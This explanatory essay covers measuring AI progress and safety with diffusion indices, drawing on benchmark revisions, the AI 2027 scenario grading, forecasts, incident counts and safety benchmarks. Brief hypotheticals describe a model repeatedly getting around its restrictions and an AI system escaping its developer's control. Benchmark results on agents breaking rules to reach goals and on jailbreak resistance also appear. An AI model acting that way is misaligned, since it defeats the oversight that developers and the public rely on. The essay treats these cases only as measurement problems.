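| Version | Leading score | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0, early 2026 | 51 (GPT-5.2) | not yet released |
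| 4.1.1, August 2026 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 63 |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 51 |

Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August, with a score of 63. A month later, the same model scored 51 and the new leaders scored 53. The new leaders were 2 points ahead of Opus 5, but an index that compared only the top score from each month would record a 10-point decline.

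Economists join two versions of a price index in the same way, using a period when both exist. Adding the 2-point lead to the old score of 63 gives 65 on the August scale, while multiplying 63 by 53/51 gives 65.5. Either method is reasonable for a small gap, but the two could diverge over many versions. We can't link 4.0 to 4.1.1 from these figures because no model appears in both rows, so part of the 12-point rise may come from the revision.

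The Artificial Analysis index mainly helps customers choose between current models, and a test every model passes would not help them. Artificial Analysis says it may also adjust the Elo conversion as models improve, to keep them distinguishable. But an index whose leader scores 51 in January and 53 in September hides most of a year's progress, so it is better to use the index for comparisons within one version and ECI for comparisons over years.

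ECI and the Artificial Analysis index sometimes give different results even for current models. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.2 on ECI in November 2026 but three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. The indices use different tests and weights, so a small gap on either one is weak evidence of which company leads.

### Grading reality against a scenario

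The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its detailed scenario *AI 2027* as a baseline. Published in April 2025, it describes how AI could take over programming and AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes dated figures, so the group can later check how far the world has progressed through the scenario.

Each prediction gets a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means reality is on schedule, 2 means it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's market valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, it reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but the actual valuation was $500 billion in October, after six months. A simple ratio of these times gives a multiplier of one third.

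The same idea works with scores. The SWE-bench score started at 72 per cent, and the scenario predicted 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. That gives a multiplier of about 0.2 if the expected path is a straight line. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

AI Futures Project first graded the scenario's predictions in early 2026 and concluded that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Individual predictions averaged higher, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. But seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the group preferred to average within each category and then across categories.

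A hypothetical example shows why that lowers the result. In it, all seven computing predictions are on schedule, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, are moving at half the predicted pace.

| Method | Calculation | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of predictions | (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15 | 73% |
| Average of categories | (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 | 60% |

This is another form of the choice between counting benchmarks and counting domains. The group argues that computing power matters less for its purpose than the capability it makes possible, which other indicators can track directly. That is a good reason to give computing less weight, though it doesn't show that the remaining categories should all be weighted equally.

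The multiplier can also be used to adjust the forecast's dates. *AI 2027* places the main acceleration from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the multiplier of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group then made the dates later by up to about a year because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

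In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, using 75 as a round figure. The previous figure was 65, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed the list, removing old benchmark and computing predictions and splitting the effect of AI on research into a public and an internal estimate. Without a regrading on the original list, it is impossible to tell how much of the ten-point rise reflects faster progress.

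### How much the scenario's baseline matters

The lowest grade in the exercise was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, with a pace of 17 per cent. On Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticised the scenario, one of the graders replied that the figure was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* appeared, METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025. By late 2025, uplift had reached roughly the level the group had originally assumed for early 2025.

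Reality is behind the scenario on this measure, but most of the gap was there from the beginning, so "17 per cent of the pace" wrongly suggests that uplift has barely grown. A late start lowers the multiplier, just as slow growth does, unless the author also corrects the starting value.

METR's time horizon has a similar problem with its baseline. At 80 per cent reliability, it was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, or roughly on schedule. The same data gave a figure of 0.66, about a third too slow, when compared with the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

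The main findings of the first grading can also be coded by direction. SWE-bench, valuation and uplift were slower than the scenario, revenue was faster, and computing power was roughly on pace.

| Time horizon compared with | Faster / on pace / slower | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central forecast (1.04) | 1 / 2 / 3 | 33 |
| Curve as first published (0.66) | 1 / 1 / 4 | 25 |

By either count, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but the group needed the average multiplier of 65 per cent to calculate new dates.

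Expert forecasts offer a less dramatic baseline. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* describes a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Progress on the benchmark was therefore slower than both the scenario and the survey predicted, while revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and far ahead of the survey.

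Three months after estimating that the world was moving at about 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's authors found it ahead of schedule on the indicator they considered most important, how much AI speeds up progress. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI itself. Eighty per cent of an extra 0.9 is 0.72, which makes a 1.72-fold speed-up, close to the 1.7-fold that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later.

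## Building an index of AI safety and readiness

Safety indicators are harder to code as progress or decline than capability indicators, because the same rise can be good or bad news. Almost everyone would count a higher score on a programming test as progress in capability. But a country that starts recording AI accidents will report more of them, and a company that finds a dangerous fault in its own model may be more careful than one that finds nothing.

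### The AGI Readiness Index

The closest existing example is Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, which measures how well prepared society will be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives in 2030. Its questions come from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030 and wrote three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it arrived. They then argued about which answers were uncertain, which questions overlapped and what readiness meant.

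Each participant had ten points to distribute among the questions, and eight questions ranked as the most informative. According to Metaculus, two of them tied for first place. One was about a law requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, submit to outside audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

Every question has a weight and a sign, which shows whether a yes should raise or lower the index. The index runs from −100 to 100. Let p be the forecast probability of a yes, w the weight, and g +1 if a yes is good news or −1 if it is bad. A formula that fits Metaculus' description is

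R = 100 × (w₁g₁(2p₁ − 1) + … + wₙgₙ(2pₙ − 1)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The term 2p − 1 converts a probability to a scale from −1 to 1, so a question with even odds adds nothing. The probabilities and weights below are invented.

| Question | Sign | Weight | Probability of yes | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will a law require outside audits? | +1 | 4 | 40% | 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8 |
| Will there be a public list of incidents? | +1 | 4 | 60% | 4 × 0.2 = +0.8 |
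| Will a company release a leading model without outside tests? | −1 | 2 | 75% | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |

The contributions add up to −1.0 and the weights to 10, so R is −10. If the probability of an audit law rises from 40 to 45 per cent, R becomes −6. If it rises to 90 per cent instead, R becomes +30. A directional score would be +1 in both cases, whereas R reflects the size of the change in probability.

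The index does not measure the size of an outcome, so a law that requires one audit a year and a law that gives inspectors permanent access to a company would both count as a yes. Once all the answers are known, every p is 0 or 1, and R is a weighted net balance.

R also treats inaction differently from a diffusion index, because it measures how ready the world is by the workshop's standards rather than whether readiness is improving. If there was no audit law in 2024 and there is still none in 2030, the answer is no and the question contributes its full negative weight to R. A diffusion index would score the question 0, for no change. If all eight questions asked about new safeguards and nobody introduced any, R would be −100 and D would be 50.

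Forecasts for some of the questions suggest where the index stands. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*, about joint safety research at the start of 2030, had a probability of 11 per cent in June 2026. The forecaster sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), about models that no outsider has tested for dangerous capabilities, rose from 60 per cent in October 2025 to 75 per cent in June 2026. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) had a probability of 58.5 per cent in October 2025.

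If all questions are weighted equally and an untested release counts against readiness, these three questions give an index of −37. Depending on the answers to the other five, the full index could be anywhere from −76 to +49.

Metaculus also has an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI by 2030. In one Metaculus question on adoption, *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, the estimate for 2029 was 71.4 per cent, from only 12 forecasters. It is not obvious whether faster adoption should raise or lower a safety index, because it spreads the benefits of AI but leaves less time to prepare for the risks.

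### Incident counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. If the incidents were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(362 + 233), or about 24, so a rise of 129 is far too large to be due to chance. But the figures include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and there are at least three possible explanations for the rise.

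| Explanation | Meaning | Directional score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More harm | AI causes harm more often each time people use it | −1 |
| More use | People use AI more, with the same risk each time | −1 for total harm, 0 for risk per use |
| Better reporting | People report a larger share of the same number of incidents | 0 for harm, +1 for monitoring |

The number of reported incidents rose by 55 per cent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If the use of AI also grew by 55 per cent, the risk per use stayed the same, and if use doubled, the risk fell by 22 per cent. Reporting would not have to improve much to explain the whole rise. If people reported one incident in five in 2024, there were 1,165 incidents in total, and if that total stayed the same in 2025, a reporting rate of 31 per cent would produce 362 reports.

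The author can split the incident count into several indicators, as with the mixed indicators discussed earlier. A count of only deaths and serious injuries depends less on reporting habits, because these are harder to overlook than minor faults. Dividing incidents by a measure of use gives the risk per use. The number of countries that require companies to report incidents measures monitoring, and a rise in that number is clearly good.

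Narrower counts are noisier, though. If serious injuries rise from 10 to 15, the standard error of the difference is 5 and the 95 per cent margin is almost 10, so the directional score is 0 even though the count rose by half.

### Training pauses

A disclosed training pause is just as ambiguous, for example when a company announces that it has stopped training a model because the model repeatedly got around its restrictions.

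| What the indicator measures | Directional score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger from AI systems | −1 | The model did something its developers had tried to prevent |
| Caution among developers | +1 | The company accepted a delay for the sake of safety |
| Openness | +1 | Companies had kept earlier pauses secret |

If a company finds a dangerous fault in its model and pauses training, an index with one indicator for danger and one for caution would give it −1 and +1, for a total of 0. A second company that has the same fault in its model but doesn't notice it and carries on training would score 0 on both indicators, for the same total. The total can't distinguish the careful company from the careless one, so the index's author should publish the two scores separately.

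A count of pauses is ambiguous, because a fall from three to one could mean that the models became safer or that the companies became less cautious. An author could instead record the share of known serious faults that led to a pause. A rise in that share is more clearly an improvement, but the measure still depends on companies disclosing faults that did not lead to a pause.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

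A better model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is better at everything. Benchmarks do seem to avoid the difficulties above, because they measure safety directly and give every model the same test.

*Safetywashing* (2024), a study by Ren and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into a single capabilities score. It then checked how closely this score, and the amount of computing used for training, correlated with results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

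| Correlation with capability | Areas of safety |
| --- | --- |
| High | Alignment, truthfulness, scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge), resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Low | Bias, resistance to attacks adapted to the model, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
| Negative | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), risk of helping to build weapons |

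A safety index built from tests of truthfulness and alignment would therefore tend to rise when companies trained larger models, even if nobody had worked on safety. The study uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

One remedy is to subtract the gain expected from capability alone. Suppose that, among past models, a truthfulness score rose by 0.8 points for every point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best model gains 15 points on that index in a year, its truthfulness score should rise by 12. If it rises by only 9, the adjusted change is −3. With a threshold of 2 points, the raw change counts as +1 and the adjusted change as −1.

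Whether to use the raw or the adjusted score depends on the purpose of the index. An index of how safe AI is should keep the raw score, because users benefit from more truthful answers whatever the cause. The adjusted score is better for judging whether safety research achieves anything beyond what general progress would have brought. It would be wrong to publish only the raw score and credit safety research with the whole rise.

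Later work on AI agents found a much weaker link. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety for its first 21 models, so the more capable ones tended to be less safe. The correlation was +0.07 for 19 newer models and −0.16 for all 40. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.45 to +0.16 for the last figure, so there may be no relationship. Models of similar capability from different companies also had different safety scores.

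Given this result, an author building an index can't assume that scores on every safety test rise with capability, or that a correlation from one group of models will hold for the next. The result doesn't contradict *Safetywashing*, which also found areas with low or negative correlations.

The same audit found that one safety test was saturated, with 11 of 22 models refusing every harmful request. It also compared agent tests with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had the strongest association with jailbreak resistance. Measures from R-Judge and InjecAgent had no significant association beyond what other information explained. Two tests described as safety tests may therefore be only weakly related.

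### Agents that are too weak to do harm

Capability can also distort a safety score in the opposite direction. An agent that can't operate a phone won't send a stranger the owner's bank details, but it isn't safe in any useful sense. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined eight phone-using agents at 684 moments when safety was at stake. General capability correlated at 0.906 with one of its safety measures but at only 0.239 with a conditional measure. Eight agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap shows that the correlation depends heavily on the measure chosen.

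An invented example with 100 risky moments shows how the two kinds of measure can disagree.

| Agent | Fails to act | Acts safely | Causes harm | No harm | Safe when able to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Newer | 5 | 80 | 15 | 85% | 80/95 = 84% |

The newer agent causes harm more often, so "no harm" scores −1. But it makes better choices when it is able to act, so "safe when able to act" scores +1. The first measure matters to people who use the agent, while its developers can learn more from the second.

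Many benchmarks may not provide enough data to score both safety and capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 40 tests of agents' behaviour and found that 24 measured only safety. A test that doesn't also check whether an agent can do the task will give a good safety score to an agent that is merely incompetent.

### Breadth and depth across model generations

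Testing a company's old and new models on the same scenarios is a cleaner way to measure change. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this for nine product families, using 40 scenarios and a panel of four judges. It measured the misalignment rate, which is how often an agent broke the rules in pursuit of its goal.

The rate fell in five families and rose in four. Counting a fall as an improvement, D is 56, which suggests slight progress. But the rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. The average change across all nine families would be an improvement only if the rate fell by an average of more than 7.5 points in the five families that improved.

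With only 40 scenarios, small changes are also unreliable. The paper bases its main claim about change over time on Grok and GPT, whose 95 per cent intervals both excluded zero. If only those two changed by more than their margins of error, the other seven would count as unchanged and D would be 39, which would change the answer to whether new models are safer than old ones from a weak yes to a weak no.

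### Grades for companies

Another way to measure safety is to grade the companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models' training data, computing power, capabilities, risks and usage policies. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that companies often disclose least about their most capable models.

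Companies probably did become more secretive, but the two averages are not strictly comparable. The later edition had some new questions and covered companies that were not in the earlier one. Suppose ten companies still averaged 58 and four newcomers averaged 15. The overall average would be 46, so two thirds of the fall would have occurred without any company disclosing less.

A fair comparison needs the same companies and questions in both years. The author could then count how many companies improved, treating newcomers as missing until their second grade. If the publisher doesn't release the detailed answers, the safest score is "missing".

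The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts give companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. The number of companies covered has varied between editions. Another problem is that the grades depend on what the experts expect. If the panel demands more each year as AI becomes more capable, a company could improve its safety work and still get the same C. That grade would correctly show that the company had only kept up with the risk, but it would be a mistake to code it as "no improvement in practices".

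Letter grades suit a directional count because nobody knows whether the step from D to C is as large as the step from C to B.

### A worked safety index

The figures above and two more forecasts are enough for a small index. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) forecasts the share of experts who will think the methods for making AI act as intended are good enough. The estimate fell from 29.8 per cent in March 2025 to 19.8 per cent in June 2026. The other forecast, the probability that the American government will require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, rose from 25 to 34 per cent between October 2025 and June 2026.

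The polarity of two indicators is open to dispute. More reported incidents could mean more harm or better monitoring. Lynch also reports that AI agents solved 93 per cent of cybersecurity problems, up from 15 per cent in 2024. This skill could help criminals break into computers or help the computers' owners find and repair weaknesses first. In the table, "harm" is the pessimistic coding and "defence" is the optimistic one.

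| Indicator | Change | Harm | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported incidents | 233 to 362 | −1 | +1 |
| Cybersecurity problems solved by AI agents | 15% to 93% | −1 | +1 |
| Misalignment rate in nine product families | 5 fell, 4 rose | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast: leading model released without outside tests | 60% to 75% | −1 | −1 |
| Forecast: American government requires safety checks | 25% to 34% | +1 | +1 |
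| Forecast: experts satisfied with alignment methods | 29.8% to 19.8% | −1 | −1 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Edition changed | missing | missing |
| **Improving / unchanged / worsening** | | 1 / 1 / 4 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| **D** | | 25 | 58 |

Changing the polarity of two indicators raises D by 33 points and reverses the conclusion. An author who published only one of these figures would mostly be reporting an opinion about incidents and hacking. Leaving out both disputed indicators gives a D of 38, but only four indicators remain, three of which are forecasts.

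Other reasonable choices also change the result. If the fall in the transparency index counts as worsening despite the new edition, the two values of D become 21 and 50. Without the three forecasts, they are 17 and 83.

The forecasts are the weakest part of the table. They describe what people expect, and a few dozen forecasters can change their minds for the same reason, such as a speech by a president. New participants can also move an estimate without anyone changing their mind. For example, the question about alignment experts had 25 forecasters at the first date and 37 at the second. These comparisons also cover periods ranging from eight to fifteen months, whereas a proper index would use the same interval for all of them.

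The table therefore doesn't show whether AI became safer in 2025 and 2026, but it does show which disagreements affect D most. Reversing the incident count alone moves D by 17 points, so it is worth splitting that count before adding more indicators.

### Can openness make up for a loss of control?

Suppose that in one year five companies publish more of their safety tests, and one AI system escapes its developer's control and does serious damage. If each of these six changes is one indicator, five indicators improve and one worsens, so B is 67 and D is 83. These scores make the year look excellent for safety despite the damage.

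Few people would accept that verdict. Greater openness might prevent a later accident, so it has some value even in a bad year, but each additional company doesn't add the same amount. The first company to publish its tests may teach the others much more than the fifth does.

Counting the incident more heavily only partly solves the problem, because the author would have to change the penalty every time the list grew. With the penalty λ described earlier, the balance is 83 − 17λ, which is negative only if λ is more than 5. If ten companies publish more tests and each has its own indicator, λ must be more than 10.

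Giving each domain equal weight makes the index more stable. If openness and control are separate domains, openness scores +1 and control scores −1, so D is 50 no matter how many companies publish their tests. But if a third domain improved, D would rise to 67 and the index would again rate the year as good.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that few benchmarks give serious failures more weight than minor ones. So even an index that kept the size of every change would often be built on data that count a small leak and a disaster as one failure each.

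### One number, two numbers or a block

A single number for AI progress is easy to remember and compare between years. To calculate it, the author must state how much weight each safeguard gets, so critics can dispute specific choices. Metaculus wants readers to disagree with the weights, because it hopes indexes will start discussions about where the world is heading.

Putting capability and safety into the same number goes too far, though, because they can move in opposite directions.

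| | Capability D | Safety D | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second year | 90 | 10 | 50 |

The average is the same in both years, although the second is far more worrying. It is also debatable whether capability should count as positive or negative, and counting it as negative would lower the second year's average from 50 to 10. Publishing two numbers instead of one average avoids having to make that choice.

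Separate diffusion indices (D) for capability and safety don't show whether safety is keeping up. If capability has a D of 100 and safety a D of 70, improvement is more widespread among the capability indicators, but the gap doesn't measure growing danger.

A blocking rule can deal with rare incidents that no amount of openness should offset. The rule has to use the number of incidents in a year, not the change from the year before. If there are no incidents in the first year, one in the second and none in the third, the directional scores are −1 for the second year and +1 for the third. The third year would look like an improvement even if nobody had fixed what went wrong. After that, the best possible score is 0, because the count can't fall below zero.

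The author should define a blocking incident in advance, for example as one in which an AI system acts without permission, causes damage above a stated amount and continues after its developer tries to stop it. An outside body should confirm the facts. The block could last at least through the year of the incident, and until outside investigators confirm that the developer has fixed the cause.

The best arrangement is probably one D for capability, another for safety, and a block that applies only to the safety verdict. A reader might then see "D = 83, verdict blocked by one loss-of-control incident".

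The rule gives companies a reason to hide incidents, because a company that discloses one could block a favourable verdict for the whole industry. Evidence from outsiders, such as victims, security researchers and former staff, should therefore count as much as a company's own announcement. When investigators discover an old incident, the author should also correct the verdict for the year it happened.

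## Testing the index as a forecast and publishing it

A reader who sees a diffusion index fall from 90 to 70 will probably want to know whether a slowdown is coming. The only way to find out is to compare past values of the index with what happened next. Economists have done this since the 1950s, with mixed results.

### Fourteen turning points

Moore compared an index of American production with the peaks and troughs of the business cycle from 1920 to 1954, except those of 1945. His index counted the industries whose output had risen since the month before, so an observer could have calculated it at the time. The table shows how many months ahead of the economy the index turned.

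| Peak | Lead (months) | Next trough | Lead (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1920 | 6 | July 1921 | 10 |
| May 1923 | 11 | July 1924 | 1 |
| October 1926 | 22 | November 1927 | 2 |
| June 1929 | 10 | March 1933 | 31 |
| May 1937 | 7 | June 1938 | 6 |
| November 1948 | 12 | October 1949 | 8 |
| July 1953 | 10 | August 1954 | 11 |

The index turned before the economy all fourteen times, and ten of the leads were between six and twelve months. Still, anyone who relied on it would sometimes have been badly wrong. It peaked in December 1924, when the expansion was five months old, and the expansion lasted another 22 months. It reached its low in August 1930, but the Depression lasted until March 1933.

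The perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because the growth rate of production might have done just as well. Anything that behaves like a growth rate turns before the total does. If production rises and falls in a smooth wave, it grows fastest halfway up, a quarter of a cycle before the peak. The first three peaks in the table are about 40 months apart, so a quarter of a cycle is about ten months, which is also the median lead.

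Broida doubted that diffusion indices could forecast well because of a similar comparison. He accepted that "historical" indices, which use turning points dated in hindsight for each component, seemed to have useful properties. But nobody could reproduce them in real time, and he thought "current" indices forecast no better than growth rates, which did not forecast well either.

Milton Lipton, writing in the same month for the National Industrial Conference Board, tested a current index on the years 1921 to 1939. The index marked all nine turning points, but its erratic movements "tended to obscure whatever lead it evidenced". He considered it useful for identifying current and near-term trends but poor for forecasting the cycle.

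Moore replied that the two kinds of index were more alike than this suggested. At the ten turns between the wars, their leads were identical four times and within five months of each other nine times. He conceded that the comparison might overstate the similarity, and recommended consulting several indices together. He also hoped to get earlier signals by asking firms what they expected. In one survey, the expected figures were available six months before the actual ones but tended to turn about three months late, so half the gain was lost. Moore thought a diffusion index might confirm or change a judgement the forecaster had already reached on other grounds, but he did not promise forecasts of production on a given date.

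Moore's own results on the severity of recessions support the doubters. He compared the share of production series that were contracting three months after each peak with how deep the contraction eventually became.

| Contraction from | Eventual severity (%) | Contracting, dated with hindsight (%) | Contracting, monthly changes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1929 | 75 | 72 | 56 |
| 1937 | 45 | 69 | 60 |
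| 1920 | 35 | 58 | 43 |
| 1923 | 22 | 51 | 56 |
| 1926 | 9 | 43 | 50 |

With hindsight, the index ranks all five contractions correctly. A random ordering would match only once in 120 times, but Moore tried thirteen indices and only two of them did. With the monthly changes available at the time, the rank correlation drops to about 0.5. Moore saw "only a faint hope" that such indices would give reliable early warnings.

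The choice of series also mattered. Among the indices dated with hindsight, business indicators chosen for following the cycle closely had a rank correlation with recession severity of only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for series that followed the cycle poorly. The chosen indicators fell in every recession, so they did not distinguish mild recessions from severe ones. An AI index made only of benchmarks that always rise together could similarly fail to distinguish small advances from large ones.

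### The Conference Board's rule

The Conference Board now looks at breadth and depth together. Its "3Ds" rule, named after duration, depth and diffusion, signals a recession when two conditions hold at once. According to the Conference Board's *Conference Board LEADING ECONOMIC INDEX JUNE 2026* (2026), they are:

1. The diffusion index of the ten leading components, measured over six months, is at or below 50.
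2. The leading index itself has fallen over those six months at an annualised rate of more than 4.3 per cent.

An annualised rate shows what the fall would amount to if it continued at the same pace for a year. If the index falls by 2.2 per cent in six months, it keeps 0.978 of its value, and 0.978² is 0.9565, so the annualised fall is 4.35 per cent.

Requiring a decline to be both broad and deep prevents some false alarms. The one-month diffusion index fell to 30 in March 2026 but was back at 70 in April (Conference Board, 2026). The two measures can also give opposite signals for much longer. In the six months to November 2025, the diffusion index was 80 but the leading index fell by 1.2 per cent (Conference Board, 2026). Most components had improved, but weak consumer expectations and new orders outweighed them.

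The rule's recent record is poor. One signal began in the summer of 2022, according to CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*. It was still on for December 2023, when the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) called the rule "reliable" and predicted that GDP would shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024. The signal ended in January 2024, returned later that year, and ended again in October. It was on again in August 2025 (*Conference Board LEADING ECONOMIC INDEX AUGUST 2025*, 2025).

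The table sets these signals against GDP and the Board's coincident index, which combines employment, income, sales and industrial production.

| Data for | Signal | What the economy did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 to December 2023 | On | Coincident index rose 0.8% in the first half of 2023 and 1.1% in the second |
| September 2024 | On | Coincident index rose 0.9% in six months |
| October 2024 | Off | Coincident index rose 0.8% in six months |
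| August 2025 | On | GDP grew 4.4% (annual rate) in the third quarter |
| November 2025 | Off | Coincident index rose 0.3% in six months |

The leading index usually turns about seven months before the economy, so a recession should have begun by early or mid-2023, but none did. By September 2024 the Board no longer fully trusted its own signal. The Conference Board (2024) headed its chart with the comment that the economy "may only slow ahead", and it had dropped the word "reliable" from the note below the chart.

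These three false alarms are strong evidence against using the rule mechanically, but they are not independent. Four of the ten components concern manufacturing, and the Board repeatedly named weak factory orders as a cause of the decline. A long slump in one sector could therefore pull down both breadth and depth, so requiring both conditions does not protect an index that draws too many of its components from that sector.

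The end of the signal in October 2024 was also a close call. The Conference Board (2024) announced that the index had stopped signalling a recession, after a fall of 2.2 per cent in six months. That is the annualised 4.35 per cent calculated above, which was so close to the threshold of 4.4 per cent then in use that rounding alone could have put it on the other side.

RTTNews reports that the leading index rose by 0.1 per cent between April and October 2026, so the depth condition was not met.

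### A test for an AI index

An author who claims that an AI index predicts something should state the claim in a form that later data could disprove. Before the first period begins, the author should publish the list of indicators, the polarity and threshold of each, the interval, and the rule for missing values.

The test must use the data as first published, because revisions can be large and a forecaster would not have had the revised figures at the time. The Conference Board's one-month diffusion index for November 2025 was 75 when it first appeared in January, but had been revised to 60 by March (Conference Board, 2026).

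The author also has to name the outcome in advance, and it should not share data with the index. Many of the benchmarks in a typical capability index are also used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a correlation between the two could come partly from shared scores. A better outcome would be the models' average gain next year on tests that did not exist when the author fixed the list. For a safety index, it could be the number of serious incidents an outside body confirms that year.

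Finally, the index's forecasts need to be compared with those of another method. The simplest is to predict that next year's gain will equal this year's. Suppose an author codes the pace of each indicator, so that 50 means "on trend", and commits to a rule: if D is above 60, the forecast is 2 points more than this year's gain; if D is below 40, it is 2 points less; otherwise, it is the same. Four invented years might look like this.

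| Last year's gain (trend forecast) | D | Index forecast | Actual gain | Trend error | Index error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 70 | 14 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 65 | 17 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 50 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 35 | 14 | 13 | 3 | 1 |

The average error is 2.25 points for the trend and 1.75 for the index. But the index was more accurate in only two of the four comparisons, with one tie and one in which it was less accurate, and luck would often produce a result at least that good.

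A convincing test takes far longer. If the index really beat the trend 70 per cent of the time, the author would need about 37 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it at the usual 5 per cent level (one-sided). That is 37 years of annual readings, or more than 18 years of half-yearly ones. Most benchmarks saturate within three years, so the author would have to replace the whole list many times during the test. Monthly updates would not shorten the test, because the periods they cover would overlap.

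Moore also had fourteen turning points, whereas the AI record contains at most a few changes of speed. A forecast that capability will improve has been right every year, so only forecasts of the pace are worth testing. The estimated acceleration of April 2024 is a single case.

Testing the index on old data is biased, because its author already knows which benchmarks rose and which ones people still use. Until an AI index has a track record on new data, its author should present it only as a description of the past period.

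### How an index can mislead

Choosing indicators after seeing the results is an easy way to bias an index. Suppose that, of 20 candidate benchmarks, ten improved and ten worsened, so D is 50. An author who drops five of the falling ones as "outdated" gets a D of 67. Each exclusion may sound reasonable by itself. The author can publish the rejected candidates with the dated list so that readers can calculate D for all 20.

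Publishing the list early creates a different problem, because AI companies then know which tests to practise. A company may train its models on similar questions until the scores rise faster than the skill. The author can check for this by keeping an unannounced second test for each domain. If scores rise by 12 points on the public tests and by 4 on the hidden ones, much of the public gain may come from practice. The hidden tests could also be harder, so the author should look for a gap that widens from year to year.

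Readers then need proof that the author did not choose the hidden tests afterwards. The author can publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden list, a short code computed from its text. Changing even one letter of the list would change the code. When the author later reveals the list, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. The tests are then no longer hidden, so the author needs new ones.

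A shift in a threshold is harder to notice. The Conference Board's depth threshold was 4.4 per cent in October 2024 and 4.1 in the release for August 2025. It was 4.3 in the next release (Conference Board, 2025). The Board had earlier described the threshold as a median, so it may move whenever the underlying historical data change, without any intent to mislead. But the fall of about 4.35 per cent in October 2024 missed the 4.4 threshold and would have met one of 4.1. The breadth condition also changed, from "below 50" to "at or below 50", and a reading of exactly 50 is common with ten components.

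The remedy is to give each set of thresholds a version number and, when a threshold changes, to calculate the latest two periods under both versions. The published rule must also be complete. The Board's note for December 2023 gave the threshold as a fall of 4.4 per cent over six months, without mentioning that the rate was annualised. The index had fallen by 2.9 per cent over six months, or 5.7 per cent annualised. The Board's chart therefore showed a signal, but a reader who followed the note literally would have found none.

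### What to publish

The United Nations' progress chart for the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 goals for 2030, is a good model because it shows a distribution. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2024* could assess 135 of the 169 targets under these goals.

| Progress since 2015 | Share of assessed targets (%) |
| --- | --- |
| On track or already met | 17 |
| Moderate | 18 |
| Marginal | 30 |
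| None | 18 |
| Reversed | 17 |

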